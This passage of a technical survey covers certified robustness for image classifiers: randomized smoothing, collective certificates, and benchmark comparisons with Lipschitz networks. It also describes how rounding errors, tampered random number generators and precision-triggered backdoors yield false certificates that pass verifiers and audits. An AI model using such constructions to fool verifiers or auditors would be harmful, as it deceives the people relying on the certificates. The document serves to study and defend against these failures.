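Correcting for two million predictions therefore raises the requirement by nine votes. But when the threshold is high, a small sample can make certification impossible. In an experiment with 300 votes, Fischer and colleagues found that certified accuracy declined gradually up to $\tau=0.92$ and then collapsed. The drop occurs there because even a unanimous vote of 300 has a p-value of $\tau^{300}$, which is above the limit for any $\tau$ over about 0.931.

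On 100 full-size Cityscapes images, SegCertify labelled 88% of the pixels correctly with a certified radius of 0.17 and abstained on 11%. The same network without smoothing labelled 91% correctly, and a network trained without noise labelled 97% correctly. The radius is small for an image of this size, since changing one colour value by 43 grey levels is enough to reach it. Certification took 93 seconds per image, compared with half a second for an ordinary prediction. Fischer and colleagues note that the deterministic methods for segmentation available at the time worked only on small models.

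Later work on segmentation has kept the same statistical framework. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses the Bonferroni correction and abstains on the pixels that fail the test.

### Collective certificates

Counting robust pixels one at a time gives the attacker too much freedom. It treats each pixel as if the attacker could choose a new perturbation for it, whereas a real attacker has to change all the predictions with a single altered image. Let $H_n$ be the set of perturbed inputs for which prediction $n$ has a valid certificate, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ be 1 if a statement is true and 0 otherwise. The number of predictions that survive any attack of size $\varepsilon$ is at least

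$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_n \mathbf{1}[x'\in H_n] \ \ \ge\ \ \sum_n\ \min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}[x'\in H_n].$$

The right-hand side counts the predictions separately, and the left-hand side is a collective certificate, which requires one $x'$ for all of them.

For example, suppose one prediction depends only on the left half of an image and another only on the right half, and each is safe from $\ell_2$ changes of less than 0.3 in its own half. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 can break either one, so certifying them separately gives a count of zero. Breaking both at once requires a perturbation of length at least $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.3^2}\approx0.42$, which exceeds the budget. The collective certificate therefore guarantees that at least one prediction survives.

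With ordinary Gaussian smoothing, the two counts are the same because the certificates for all pixels are balls around the same image. Any perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ therefore falls outside every ball with a radius below $\varepsilon$. An earlier collective certificate avoided this by using networks in which each prediction depends on a small, known part of the input. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to networks in which each prediction uses the whole input but relies mostly on nearby parts.

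This scheme divides the image into a grid and smooths the predictions in each cell with noise that is low in that cell and higher in cells farther away. Accuracy suffers less because the most relevant pixels stay fairly clean. Each prediction's certificate covers larger changes in distant cells than in nearby ones. The noise pattern depends on the prediction but not on the particular image, so the scheme avoids the problem with input-dependent noise levels.

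For the $\ell_2$ norm, the certificate for prediction $n$ covers all perturbations with $\sum_d w_d^{(n)}\delta_d^2 < \eta^{(n)}$, where $\delta_d$ is the change to input value $d$. The weight $w_d^{(n)}$ is small where the noise is high. To find the best attack, let $b_d=\delta_d^2$ be the part of the attacker's budget that goes to input value $d$, and let $t_n$ be 1 if prediction $n$ is certain to survive and 0 otherwise. The program minimizes $\sum_n t_n$ subject to

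$$\sum_d b_d \le \varepsilon^2, \qquad \sum_d w_d^{(n)} b_d \ \ge\ (1-t_n)\,\eta^{(n)} \ \text{ for every } n.$$

The second condition lets the attacker set $t_n$ to 0 only if the perturbation falls outside that prediction's certified region. The resulting problem is a mixed-integer program like those in exact verification, and it grows with the number of inputs and predictions. Schuchardt and colleagues keep it small by giving all values in a grid cell the same noise level and rounding the certificates' sizes to a few values. They also derive a linear relaxation that is faster to solve and still sound. In their experiments on image segmentation and on classifying the nodes of a network, localized smoothing achieved higher accuracy and stronger certificates than existing methods.

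The optimization involves no sampling, but if the separate certificates come from sampled votes, they must all hold at once, so $\alpha$ still has to be divided among them. With deterministic certificates of the same form, the collective guarantee would have no failure probability.

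## How rounding and random number generators affect both kinds of certificate

The proofs behind both kinds of certificate assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so they round the result of almost every operation. The common single-precision format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. The rounding errors are usually tiny, but they can make either kind of certificate false.

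### How rounding breaks the smoothing theorem

The radius theorem works because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap, so the base function $f$ can't reliably determine which input a copy came from. Voráček and Hein show that rounding can destroy this overlap, because the last digits of a noisy value depend on the input.

Arithmetic with three significant decimal digits is enough to show how. Adding noise of 0.0123 to an input of 0.824 gives 0.8363, which rounds to 0.836. Adding the same noise to an input of 0 gives 0.0123, which needs no rounding. Suppose $f$ subtracts 0.824 from the value it receives, adds 0.824 back, and returns A if this recovers the original value and B otherwise.

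| Input | Noisy value | After subtracting 0.824 | After adding it back | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.824 | 0.836 | 0.012 | 0.836 | A |
| 0 | 0.0123 | −0.812 | 0.012 | B |

With exact arithmetic, $f$ would return A for every value, so any certificate for A would be true, but the computer runs a different function.

Voráček and Hein tried this in ordinary floating-point arithmetic with $\sigma=0.5$ and an input of 210/255, or about 0.82. With 100,000 votes, the Clopper-Pearson bound gives a certified radius of 1.9 for A. But at an input of 0, well inside that radius, A gets only 46% of the votes and the smoothed classifier returns B. That is about 25 standard deviations below one half, so sampling error can't explain it. CERTIFY would issue this false certificate in practically every run, even with $\alpha=0.001$, because $\alpha$ limits only errors from unlucky samples.

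On images, much smaller changes are enough, because $f$ can apply the same test to every pixel value. For each CIFAR-10 test image, Voráček and Hein built a function whose votes at $\sigma=1$ gave the maximum radius of 3.81. They then raised 512 randomly chosen pixel values by one grey level each, a change of $\ell_2$ length $\sqrt{512}/255\approx0.089$. After this change, the certified class got at most 20% of the votes.

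The effect is so strong because small differences between individual pixels add up. Voráček and Hein estimate that, for most pixel values, a shift of at most two grey levels can leave at least a 1% chance that the noisy value could not have come from the shifted pixel. If this holds for 1,536 of an image's 3,072 values, the chance that a whole noisy copy could have come from either image is at most $0.99^{1536}$, or about two in ten million. The two distributions of noisy copies therefore barely overlap after rounding, although the theorem assumes that they overlap heavily.

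Voráček and Hein also constructed a classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, sorted into two classes, even though each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A company could combine such a function with an ordinary network to pass an audit on a test set it had obtained in advance. They found no substantial effect on the ordinary trained networks they tested, but the theorem has to hold for any $f$, and these functions are counterexamples.

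### Noise on a grid

One remedy is to round each noisy image to a coarse grid before $f$ receives it, which removes the revealing digits. Voráček and Hein first consider rounding after adding ordinary noise. A tiny error can still matter when a noisy value lies almost exactly between two grid points. They estimate that about 99.7% of noisy CIFAR-10 images would have no such value, but only about 86% of noisy ImageNet images. This remedy also doesn't control the rounding errors made by the software that generates Gaussian noise.

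Their solution is to draw the rounded noise directly. Suppose pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Rounding $x+\varepsilon$ to the nearest whole number gives the same result as adding the rounded noise to $x$, so the program only needs whole-number noise. The probability of drawing the whole number $a$ is

$$\mathbb{P}(a) = \Phi\Big(\frac{a+\frac12}{s}\Big) - \Phi\Big(\frac{a-\frac12}{s}\Big),$$

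where $s$ is the noise level in grey levels. At $\sigma=0.25$, $s$ is 63.75 and about 0.6% of the pixel values stay unchanged. (The method also limits the noisy values to a wide finite range.)

The program computes these probabilities once, with as many digits as it needs, and turns them into thresholds. For each pixel value, it then draws a random 64-bit integer and compares it with the thresholds. If the integer equals a threshold, the program counts that noisy copy as a vote against the class it is certifying. Even without this precaution, the chance of any incorrect draw in 100,000 noisy ImageNet images would be less than four in a million.

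The radius formula stays the same because the theorem allows any base function, including one that rounds its input before running the network. The certificate therefore applies to the smoothed version of this combined function. In the counterexample above, the method certifies a radius of 0.6, which is less than the distance of 0.82 between the two inputs.

On one CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy never differed from the standard method's by more than 0.4 percentage points at any tabulated radius. The time per image depends on whether the program reuses its noise:

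| Dataset and votes | Standard noise | Grid noise, reused | Grid noise, new for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 votes | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet, 10,000 votes | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

A public service needs new noise for each query, so it would incur the overhead in the last column. Voráček and Hein attribute that overhead to their implementation rather than to the method.

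The method suits images because their values already lie on a grid. For other data, the program can certify the nearest grid point and subtract its distance from the input. With 3,072 values and a grid spacing of 0.001, this reduces the radius by at most 0.028. (The paper gives 0.055, which is the figure for a rounding error twice as large.)

### An attack that may have found only bad luck

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, had already reported floating-point attacks on smoothing. They trained a small network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and looked for a perturbation that fooled the base network. They then created 1,000 variants that differed only in the last digits and ran the smoothed classifier on each. An attack succeeded if any variant within the certified radius received a different class. The table shows how many certified images they attacked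 successfully.

| Noise level | 100 votes | 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma=1$ | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| $\sigma=3$ | 8.81% | 0.38% |
| $\sigma=5$ | 17.00% | 2.56% |
| $\sigma=7$ | 21.11% | 4.79% |

Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result, and they object that it doesn't show any certificate was false. The certificate concerns the ideal classifier $g$, but Jin and colleagues appear to have taken a single majority vote at each attacked point. The wrong class can win such a vote by chance even if $g$ hasn't changed. To show that $g$ returns another class at the attacked point, an attacker needs enough votes for a confidence bound there too.

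Trying 1,000 variants makes a wrong answer more likely. In the earlier worked example, a simple majority of 100 votes can be wrong in slightly under 1% of calls at a distance of 0.5. At that rate, the chance of at least one wrong answer in 1,000 independent attempts is over 99%, even though the certificate is true.

The table fits this explanation because the success rate fell sharply between 100 and 10,000 votes, and taking more votes reduces sampling errors but not rounding errors. Rounding may still have played a part. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how their success rate relates to $\alpha$. The counterexample by Voráček and Hein is stronger evidence that rounding matters, because the difference in vote shares is far too large to be due to chance.

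### When the random numbers are wrong

CERTIFY's guarantee also assumes that the noise draws are independent and follow the stated Gaussian distribution. Most programs use a pseudorandom number generator, which computes a random-looking sequence from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who knows the generator and its seed can reproduce the sequence.

Voráček and Hein point out that a probability guarantee strictly requires true random numbers. They suggest a cryptographically secure generator as a reasonable substitute. No efficient test can distinguish such a generator's output from true randomness with more than negligible success. Even their grid method needs fair coin tosses, and in their experiments they assumed that a standard library function supplied them.

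An error in the noise distribution can make the radius wrong even when the vote count is valid. Suppose a program assumes $\sigma=0.25$, but a fault halves the standard deviation to 0.125. For a linear classifier whose boundary is 0.25 away, 97.7% of the votes go to the correct side. The program computes a radius of $0.25\times2=0.5$, twice the true distance. The Clopper-Pearson bound is correct for the noise that the program drew, so drawing more samples would not correct the radius.

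*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* tests what happens when an attacker tampers with the random number generator, using 500 CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 votes each. Among images whose predicted class stayed the same, the most effective tampering made the reported radius more than 1.5 times the original for 28%, and 81 times the original for one image. The classifier's accuracy changed too little to alert a user who monitored only accuracy. The attacker needs access to the software or hardware that supplies the noise. This is a strong assumption, but it has a precedent in cryptography, where the US National Security Agency put a backdoor in a standard generator.

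The usual checks can miss such tampering. The US standards agency NIST publishes 15 tests for random bits. The three most sensitive tests began to detect the two subtlest versions of the attack clearly only on sequences of more than 100,000 bits, although NIST's recommended minimum for those tests is 100 bits. A common test of whether numbers follow a Gaussian distribution also missed one version of the attack when run on 5,000 draws.

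The study therefore recommends testing the Gaussian noise as well as the raw bits. Each test detects different faults, so it recommends using several, with samples of about 100,000 draws. Passing them doesn't prove that a generator is good, and a sound generator occasionally fails one, so experts should also be able to inspect its design and code. The full NIST tests take hours, too long to run continuously, and the study suggests separate checks for approving a system and for detecting attacks while it runs.

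A deterministic verifier doesn't depend on random numbers in this way. If it uses them to decide which case to examine first, a faulty generator can slow down a sound search but can't make the verifier prove a false claim.

### Rounding inside a verifier

Rounding also causes problems for deterministic verification. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, distinguishes rounding in the verifier's calculations from rounding in the network's own calculations.

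A verifier's calculations can go wrong when its bounds are very close to the truth. Dániel Zombori and co-workers demonstrated this in 2021 with a network containing a hidden backdoor. As Murray recounts, a complete verifier reported the network as robust although certain trigger inputs changed the network's answer. The attack exploited numerical errors in the verifier's mixed-integer solver. Also in 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard obtained false certificates from complete verifiers by searching for inputs almost exactly at the certified distance from a decision boundary. They made these synthetic inputs by adjusting the brightness of test images.

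Jin and colleagues found adversarial examples for 9,671 unaltered test images of handwritten digits, then used a mixed-integer verifier to check whether the network was robust around each image up to the distance of its adversarial example. The verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of the images, or 15.8%. In a similar experiment on a much simpler network, β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images.

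These rates probably overstate the verifiers' own errors, because Jin and colleagues also measured the length of each perturbation in floating-point arithmetic. Some perturbations may therefore have been slightly longer than the certified radius. On linear classifiers, the highest success rate for any pair of digits fell from 23.24% with ordinary length calculations to 0.16% with a guaranteed upper bound on the length.

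To account for rounding error, Jin and colleagues recommend outward rounding. The program represents each number as an interval and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact result. The certificate then uses the lower end of the interval for the radius. On randomly generated linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate from about 50% to zero. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius isn't reliable, because rounding error grows with the size of the numbers and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier for which the error reached about 1,000.

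A verifier can also avoid rounding by calculating with exact fractions. Tobler and co-workers did this in a Lipschitz certifier and formally proved the program correct. But calculating this way is slow. Murray reports that bounding the weight matrices of a CIFAR-10 network took tens of hours with exact fractions. His method used double-precision arithmetic, tracked the rounding error, and took 19.5 seconds.

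### Proofs that another program can check

A third remedy is for the verifier to produce a proof that a simpler program can check. For the small network from the background section, at a radius of 0.45, the proof consists of two cases, one with B's unit on and one with it off, and the lower bound on A's lead in each.

The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every possibility and that both bounds are correct. It can use exact fractions and doesn't need a record of how the verifier found the cases. In a larger network, the verifier can prove each case by contradiction. It assumes that another class ties or wins, adds this assumption to the case's linear constraints, and supplies a multiplier for each constraint. Multiplying the constraints by these multipliers and adding the results gives an impossible statement such as $0\ge1$.

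If the solver outputs a proof, a checker can confirm a "holds" verdict, just as a counterexample can already be checked. A user no longer has to trust the solver, its heuristics or its rounding, but still has to trust the checker and the translation of the network into constraints. Proofs can become very large, because an exact search may need exponentially many cases.

### The proof and the deployed network

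A correct proof about the real-number network may not hold for the network that runs on a computer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that the order of operations alone can change the result. In double precision, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because rounding drops the 1. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order from run to run, so an ordinary network doesn't always give exactly the same output for the same input.

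Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally in one computing environment and change their answers in another. One classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in double precision but 0.11% in single precision. Another, running on a graphics processor, got 0.11% right when given images one at a time and 98.11% right when given batches of ten.

In tests of eight verifiers on the first 100 test images, all ten configurations failed to detect either the backdoor that responded to precision or the hardest version of the one that responded to the order of addition. The latter didn't activate in any of the eight environments tested, but a different order of addition could trigger it. Outward rounding alone doesn't solve this problem, because it guarantees bounds on the exact result, not on every result that a computer might produce. If the environment is deterministic, a verifier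 can obtain valid bounds by following the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules.

Murray studied the same gap for Lipschitz certificates, whose bounds are usually loose enough to leave some room for error. Voráček and Hein had expected rounding errors to stay very small in Lipschitz networks. When Murray searched ordinary 8-bit images against three normally trained networks, he found no counterexamples at the standard radii. He did find counterexamples at radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$.

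Murray then modified the networks by adding a constant of a million or more to each unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect at the output. In exact arithmetic, this leaves the certificates unchanged. But neighbouring single-precision numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes much of the small signal that determines the class. The modified handwritten-digit network was still 98.33% accurate. Tobler and co-workers' formally verified certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. On CIFAR-10, he found counterexamples for 370 of the certified images, or 7.9%.

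A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because rounding makes the output jump by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. Murray's method requires the network's lead to exceed the usual Lipschitz allowance plus a bound on the rounding error throughout the ball. The table shows the share of test images certified for single-precision networks. The last column uses extra double-precision measurements to tighten the rounding bound.

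| Dataset | $\ell_2$ radius | Ignoring rounding | Including rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs are large compared with the certified radius. The rounding bound grows with the size of the input, while the Lipschitz allowance grows only with the radius. In double precision, allowing for rounding removed no certificates on any of the networks. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the Python program that applies it is not formally verified.

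Most current verifiers don't include such an allowance. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, among the tools that assume exact arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations. Szász and colleagues are more favourable about the tools' own calculations and say that bound-propagation methods of this family correctly bound the real-number network. Both say that these guarantees don't extend to the network as deployed. A deterministic certificate therefore has no sampling error, but it can still be false because of rounding or a software fault, and no $\alpha$ bounds how often this happens.

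Smoothing has an advantage here because CERTIFY runs the deployed network instead of analysing a mathematical model of it. Any rounding inside the network is part of the base function, and the theorem holds for any base function, even a random one. With grid noise and sound random numbers, the certificate covers this rounding, provided that calls to the network are independent and that predictions use the same precision, hardware and batch size as certification. If an operator certifies in double precision but deploys in single precision, the votes came from a different base function and the certificate does not apply to the deployed network.

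## Measured comparisons of smoothing and deterministic certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* lists a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 56.08% for randomized smoothing and 35.0% for a deterministic Lipschitz network, both at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.14. Smoothing took 2,000 network passes per image, compared with one for the Lipschitz network. The two entries also differ in architecture, training and strength of guarantee, so the 21-point gap doesn't measure the effect of smoothing alone.

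### Conditions for a fair comparison

Two certified accuracies are comparable only if they use the same norm, radius and data, with pixel values on the same scale. Dividing every pixel value by 0.25, for example, makes every distance four times as large. When Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with two older methods, they preprocessed the images as each older method had done. They warn that the CIFAR-10 radii in that experiment can't be compared with the others in their paper.

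Hu and colleagues point out that most evaluations of smoothing have used 1,000 test images or fewer because smoothing takes so much computation. With 1,000 images, the sampling error is about three percentage points, so a two-point lead may be chance.

Some papers report the share of images certified, whether or not the predicted class is correct. In the comparison above, smoothing certified 70.06% of the images, including the 14% of all images whose prediction was stable but wrong. Comparing the 70.06% with the Lipschitz network's 35.0%, which counts only correct predictions, would widen the gap from 21 points to 35.

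A smoothing result also needs its failure probability and number of votes. Here they were 5% and 1,950, with 50 more votes to choose the class. To certify a radius of 0.14 at $\sigma=0.5$, the leading class needs a true share of about 61.0%. The share it has to win in the sample depends on the settings:

| Votes | Failure probability | Share needed in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1,950 | 5% | 62.9% |
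| 1,950 | 0.1% | 64.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 61.5% |

Only images whose share lies between these thresholds would gain or lose a certificate, so stricter settings would probably change the 56.08% only slightly. The effect would be larger at a radius near the sampling ceiling.

The computation has two parts, prediction and certification, because a system may need to classify every input but certify only some. The same paper reports both for its own method, ProxC, which approves predictions with a quick, calibrated test.

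| Method | Guarantee | Images certified or approved | Passes to certify | Passes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | For each input, up to 5% failure | 70.06% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | Average over inputs | 56.11% | 1 | 51 |
| ProxC, with smoothing as a fallback | Average over inputs | 72.35% | 779 | 829 |

The last row is higher than the first because some images pass the quick test but fail full certification. The 2.29-point difference equals ProxC's reported error rate. According to a caption, the Lipschitz network's 35.0% isn't directly comparable with ProxC's average guarantee, because it comes from a different architecture and holds for each input. The different architecture also weakens the comparison with ordinary smoothing.

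The number of passes is only a rough measure of compute because the networks differ in size. ResNet-50, which Cohen and colleagues smoothed on ImageNet, has about 25 million parameters, and the largest LipNeXt has two billion. If compute grew in proportion to parameters, one pass through LipNeXt would take the same compute as 80 passes through ResNet-50. The deterministic certificate would still take about 1/25 of the compute of 2,000 ResNet-50 passes.

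The choice of noise level can also make comparisons misleading. The best ImageNet figures that Cohen and colleagues report at different radii come from different classifiers (see the section on combining certificates). On CIFAR-10, their best accuracy is 83% on unaltered images, and their best certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 is 14%. The classifier that scores 83% certifies no images at a radius of 0.5, and the one that scores 14% is right on only 47% of unaltered images.

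A curve that shows the best certified accuracy among several smoothed classifiers at each radius is an upper envelope. Comparing it with the curve of one deterministic network favors smoothing, because the smoothed classifier can change from one radius to the next while the deterministic network stays fixed. A fair plot shows either one classifier of each kind or an envelope over several of each kind.

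### Early comparisons

The strongest deterministic baseline in Cohen and colleagues' paper was a method Eric Wong and co-workers published in 2018. It bounds a network's outputs with a convex relaxation and trains the network to do well on that bound. Its largest public model for CIFAR-10 was a small residual network, in which each block adds its result to its input.

Cohen and colleagues smoothed two networks for the comparison, one with the same small architecture as Wong's models and one with 110 layers. The 110-layer network certified substantially more images than Wong's models at every radius. The small network also certified more than Wong's models, except at the smallest radii.

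The gap between the two smoothed classifiers shows the effect of a larger network. In the same-architecture comparison, size can't explain smoothing's lead, but the two methods still differ in training, bound and type of guarantee. Cohen and colleagues attribute the lead to training. They cite Wong and co-workers, who remarked that their own networks are typically regularized so strongly that many weights become exactly zero. Training for smoothing doesn't have this effect, because the certificate doesn't require simple layers. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of training from that of the bound.

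Another of their experiments isolates the effect of the bound by calculating certificates for one smoothed ImageNet classifier with three successive formulas. If the leading class has 99% of the votes and the runner-up has 1%, the formula that Lecuyer and co-workers derived from differential privacy gives a radius of about $0.56\sigma$, and Cohen and colleagues' formula gives $2.33\sigma$. The classifier and its votes are the same in both cases, so the fourfold increase comes entirely from the change of formula.

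A smoothed 20-layer network certified more images than the released models from either of the other two deterministic methods, but these comparisons are less informative because the smoothed network was larger.

In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and co-workers improved the base network further by using two ready-made models in sequence. A diffusion model, trained to generate images by removing noise, cleans each noisy copy in a single step, and a large image classifier then labels the result. Together, the two models form one base network $f$, so the radius theorem applies unchanged.

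On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy to 71% at a radius of 0.5 and 54% at 1, compared with 49% and 37% in 2019. On CIFAR-10, with further training of the classifier, it reached about 79% at 0.25 and 65% at 0.5. The formula for the radius was the same as in 2019, so the gains come from a better and much larger base network. The ImageNet classifier had also been trained on images outside the usual training set. Each vote takes more compute because it requires a pass through both models.

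### Lipschitz networks since 2023

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches for the $\ell_2$ norm. The 35.0% in the opening comparison is from LiResNet, a Lipschitz network from 2023. BRONet followed in 2025 and LipNeXt in 2026. The next table gives CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues compiled. Some networks were also trained on images from a diffusion model.

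| Network | Parameters | Artificial images | No attack | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 83 million | No | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
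| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Extra data accounts for most of the progress in this table. Adding artificial images to the training data of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt raised its certified accuracy by 6.0, 9.2 and 11.6 points at the three radii. With those images, it leads BRONet by less than one point at each radius, although it has almost four times as many parameters.

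Without extra data, a larger network doesn't reliably help. Going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy by 2.0 points at the smallest radius and lowered it by 2.6 points at the largest. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. More data also has diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy.

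Carlini and co-workers' denoised smoothing reaches 65% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, higher than LipNeXt's 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42. Both methods benefit from a diffusion model, but LipNeXt uses artificial images only in training, whereas denoised smoothing has to run the diffusion model for every vote.

### Where the ImageNet gap comes from

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues train a separate two-billion-parameter LipNeXt for each of two radii. Their results can be compared with those of a single smoothed ResNet-50 from 2019, the one with $\sigma=0.5$.

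| Classifier | No attack | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ResNet-50, $\sigma=0.5$ | 57% | At least 46% | 46% | 37% |
| LipNeXt trained for radius 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |
| LipNeXt trained for radius 1 | 41.0% | – | – | 22.4% |

Cohen and colleagues don't tabulate certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14, but it can't rise with the radius, so it must be at least 46%, the figure at 0.5. Linear interpolation between the neighbouring figures gives about 54%. One smoothed classifier therefore has higher certified accuracy than two Lipschitz networks, each compared at the radius for which it was trained. The smoothing figures come from only 500 images, but a sampling error of four or five points is too small to explain the 15-point gap at radius 1.

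Model size can't explain smoothing's lead, because LipNeXt has about 80 times as many parameters as the smoothed model. Size does help Lipschitz networks on ImageNet. On 400 of its classes, increasing the width of a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On the full dataset, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points.

Sampling doesn't explain the lead either. It usually makes the certified radii smaller than those from exact vote shares, and the correction for possible false certificates is only about one point.

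At radius 1, part of the 15-point gap comes from a difference in accuracy on unaltered images. The smoothed classifier labels 57% of these images correctly and certifies 65% of those, while LipNeXt labels 41.0% correctly and certifies 55% of those. If LipNeXt matched the smoothed classifier's accuracy and kept its own certification rate, it would certify about 31% of all images. By this rough calculation, the difference in accuracy accounts for about 9 of the 15 points, and LipNeXt's lower certification rate accounts for the other 6.

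At the smaller radius, the two classifiers have the same ordinary accuracy, so the whole gap comes from how many correct predictions each method can certify. Either LipNeXt is less robust or its certificates underestimate its robustness by more. The Lipschitz certificate is calculated as if the predicted class's lead shrinks at the fastest permitted rate until another class catches up. If the network's scores change more slowly than that, the true radius is larger than the certified one. Searching for successful attacks just beyond the certified radii could show how much of the gap this explains.

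Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with $\sigma=0.25$, searching for adversarial examples beyond each image's certified radius $R$. They found one within $1.5R$ for 17% of the images and within $2R$ for 53%, so the true radius is less than twice the certified one for about half of the certified images. The remaining images may be more robust, or the attack may have missed adversarial examples within that distance.

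Verifying an ordinary network without changing it wouldn't close the gap. Brau and colleagues plot the predicted class's lead in an ordinary 56-layer network around one CIFAR-10 image. The lead falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so even a complete verifier couldn't certify a larger radius there. A Lipschitz network has a certified radius of 0.24 at the same image.

Hu and colleagues claim that LipNeXt improves on earlier Lipschitz networks by three points at radius 0.14. However, BRONet reached 40.7% there when trained with artificial images, compared with LipNeXt's 41.2%. LipNeXt used no artificial images on ImageNet but had more than 20 times as many parameters, so little can be concluded about the two designs from this comparison. LipNeXt's gain is clearer at radius 1, where LiResNet has 14.2%, although LipNeXt is also a much larger network.

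Hu and colleagues also object to smoothing on principle, because they consider even a 0.1% rate of false certificates unacceptable for security. They say that lowering this rate would require many more noisy copies, but that is too strong for most inputs. In the earlier worked example, dividing $\alpha$ by 1,000 reduced the radius by less than 1% with the same votes.

Deterministic scores can also be wrong if the program miscalculates the Lipschitz constant. The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the constant too small and every radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe an exploit of GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method, in which the program certified 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58. An attack found adversarial examples within that distance for more than that share of the digits.

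Rounding errors raise a related concern about LipNeXt, which trains in a format with only about three significant decimal digits. Its guarantee requires matrices that never lengthen a vector. Hu and colleagues restore this property after each pass through the training data, but rounding can still disturb it slightly. A LipNeXt with 32 blocks applies 96 such matrices. If each lengthened some vectors by 0.1%, the network's Lipschitz constant could reach 1.10 instead of 1, and the reported radii could be about 10% too large. Nobody has shown that LipNeXt's errors are this large.

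### What general verifiers can handle

Lipschitz certificates require a specially designed network. General verifiers accept many ordinary designs, and their annual competition gives an idea of the sizes they attempt. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of problems, including these:

| Problem set | Parameters | Input values that can vary |
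|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Residual networks on CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Residual networks on Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Image generators for driving scenes | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 |

These are the sizes of the networks in the competition, but a tool can fail to settle any given problem. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. The image generators are large but have only five inputs that can vary. Some of the VGG-16 problems let an attacker change only one pixel, while others allow changes to every pixel.

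A high score in the competition doesn't imply high certified accuracy. The transformer problems exclude images on which an attack succeeded and images that simple bounds could verify. They include 100 images for each of two networks, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 1/255 and a limit of 100 seconds per image. The share of problems that a tool solves therefore measures its performance on hard cases. The two transformers had ordinary accuracies of about 60% and 62%, compared with 92.7% for the largest LipNeXt in the CIFAR-10 table.

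Smoothing isn't always slower than deterministic verification. In 2019 it took less than two minutes per image even on ImageNet, and its running time is predictable. A competition for deterministic verifiers allowed up to six hours per problem set, or 216 seconds per image for a set of 100, and a verifier that runs out of time returns no result. The hardware differed, so this comparison is approximate.

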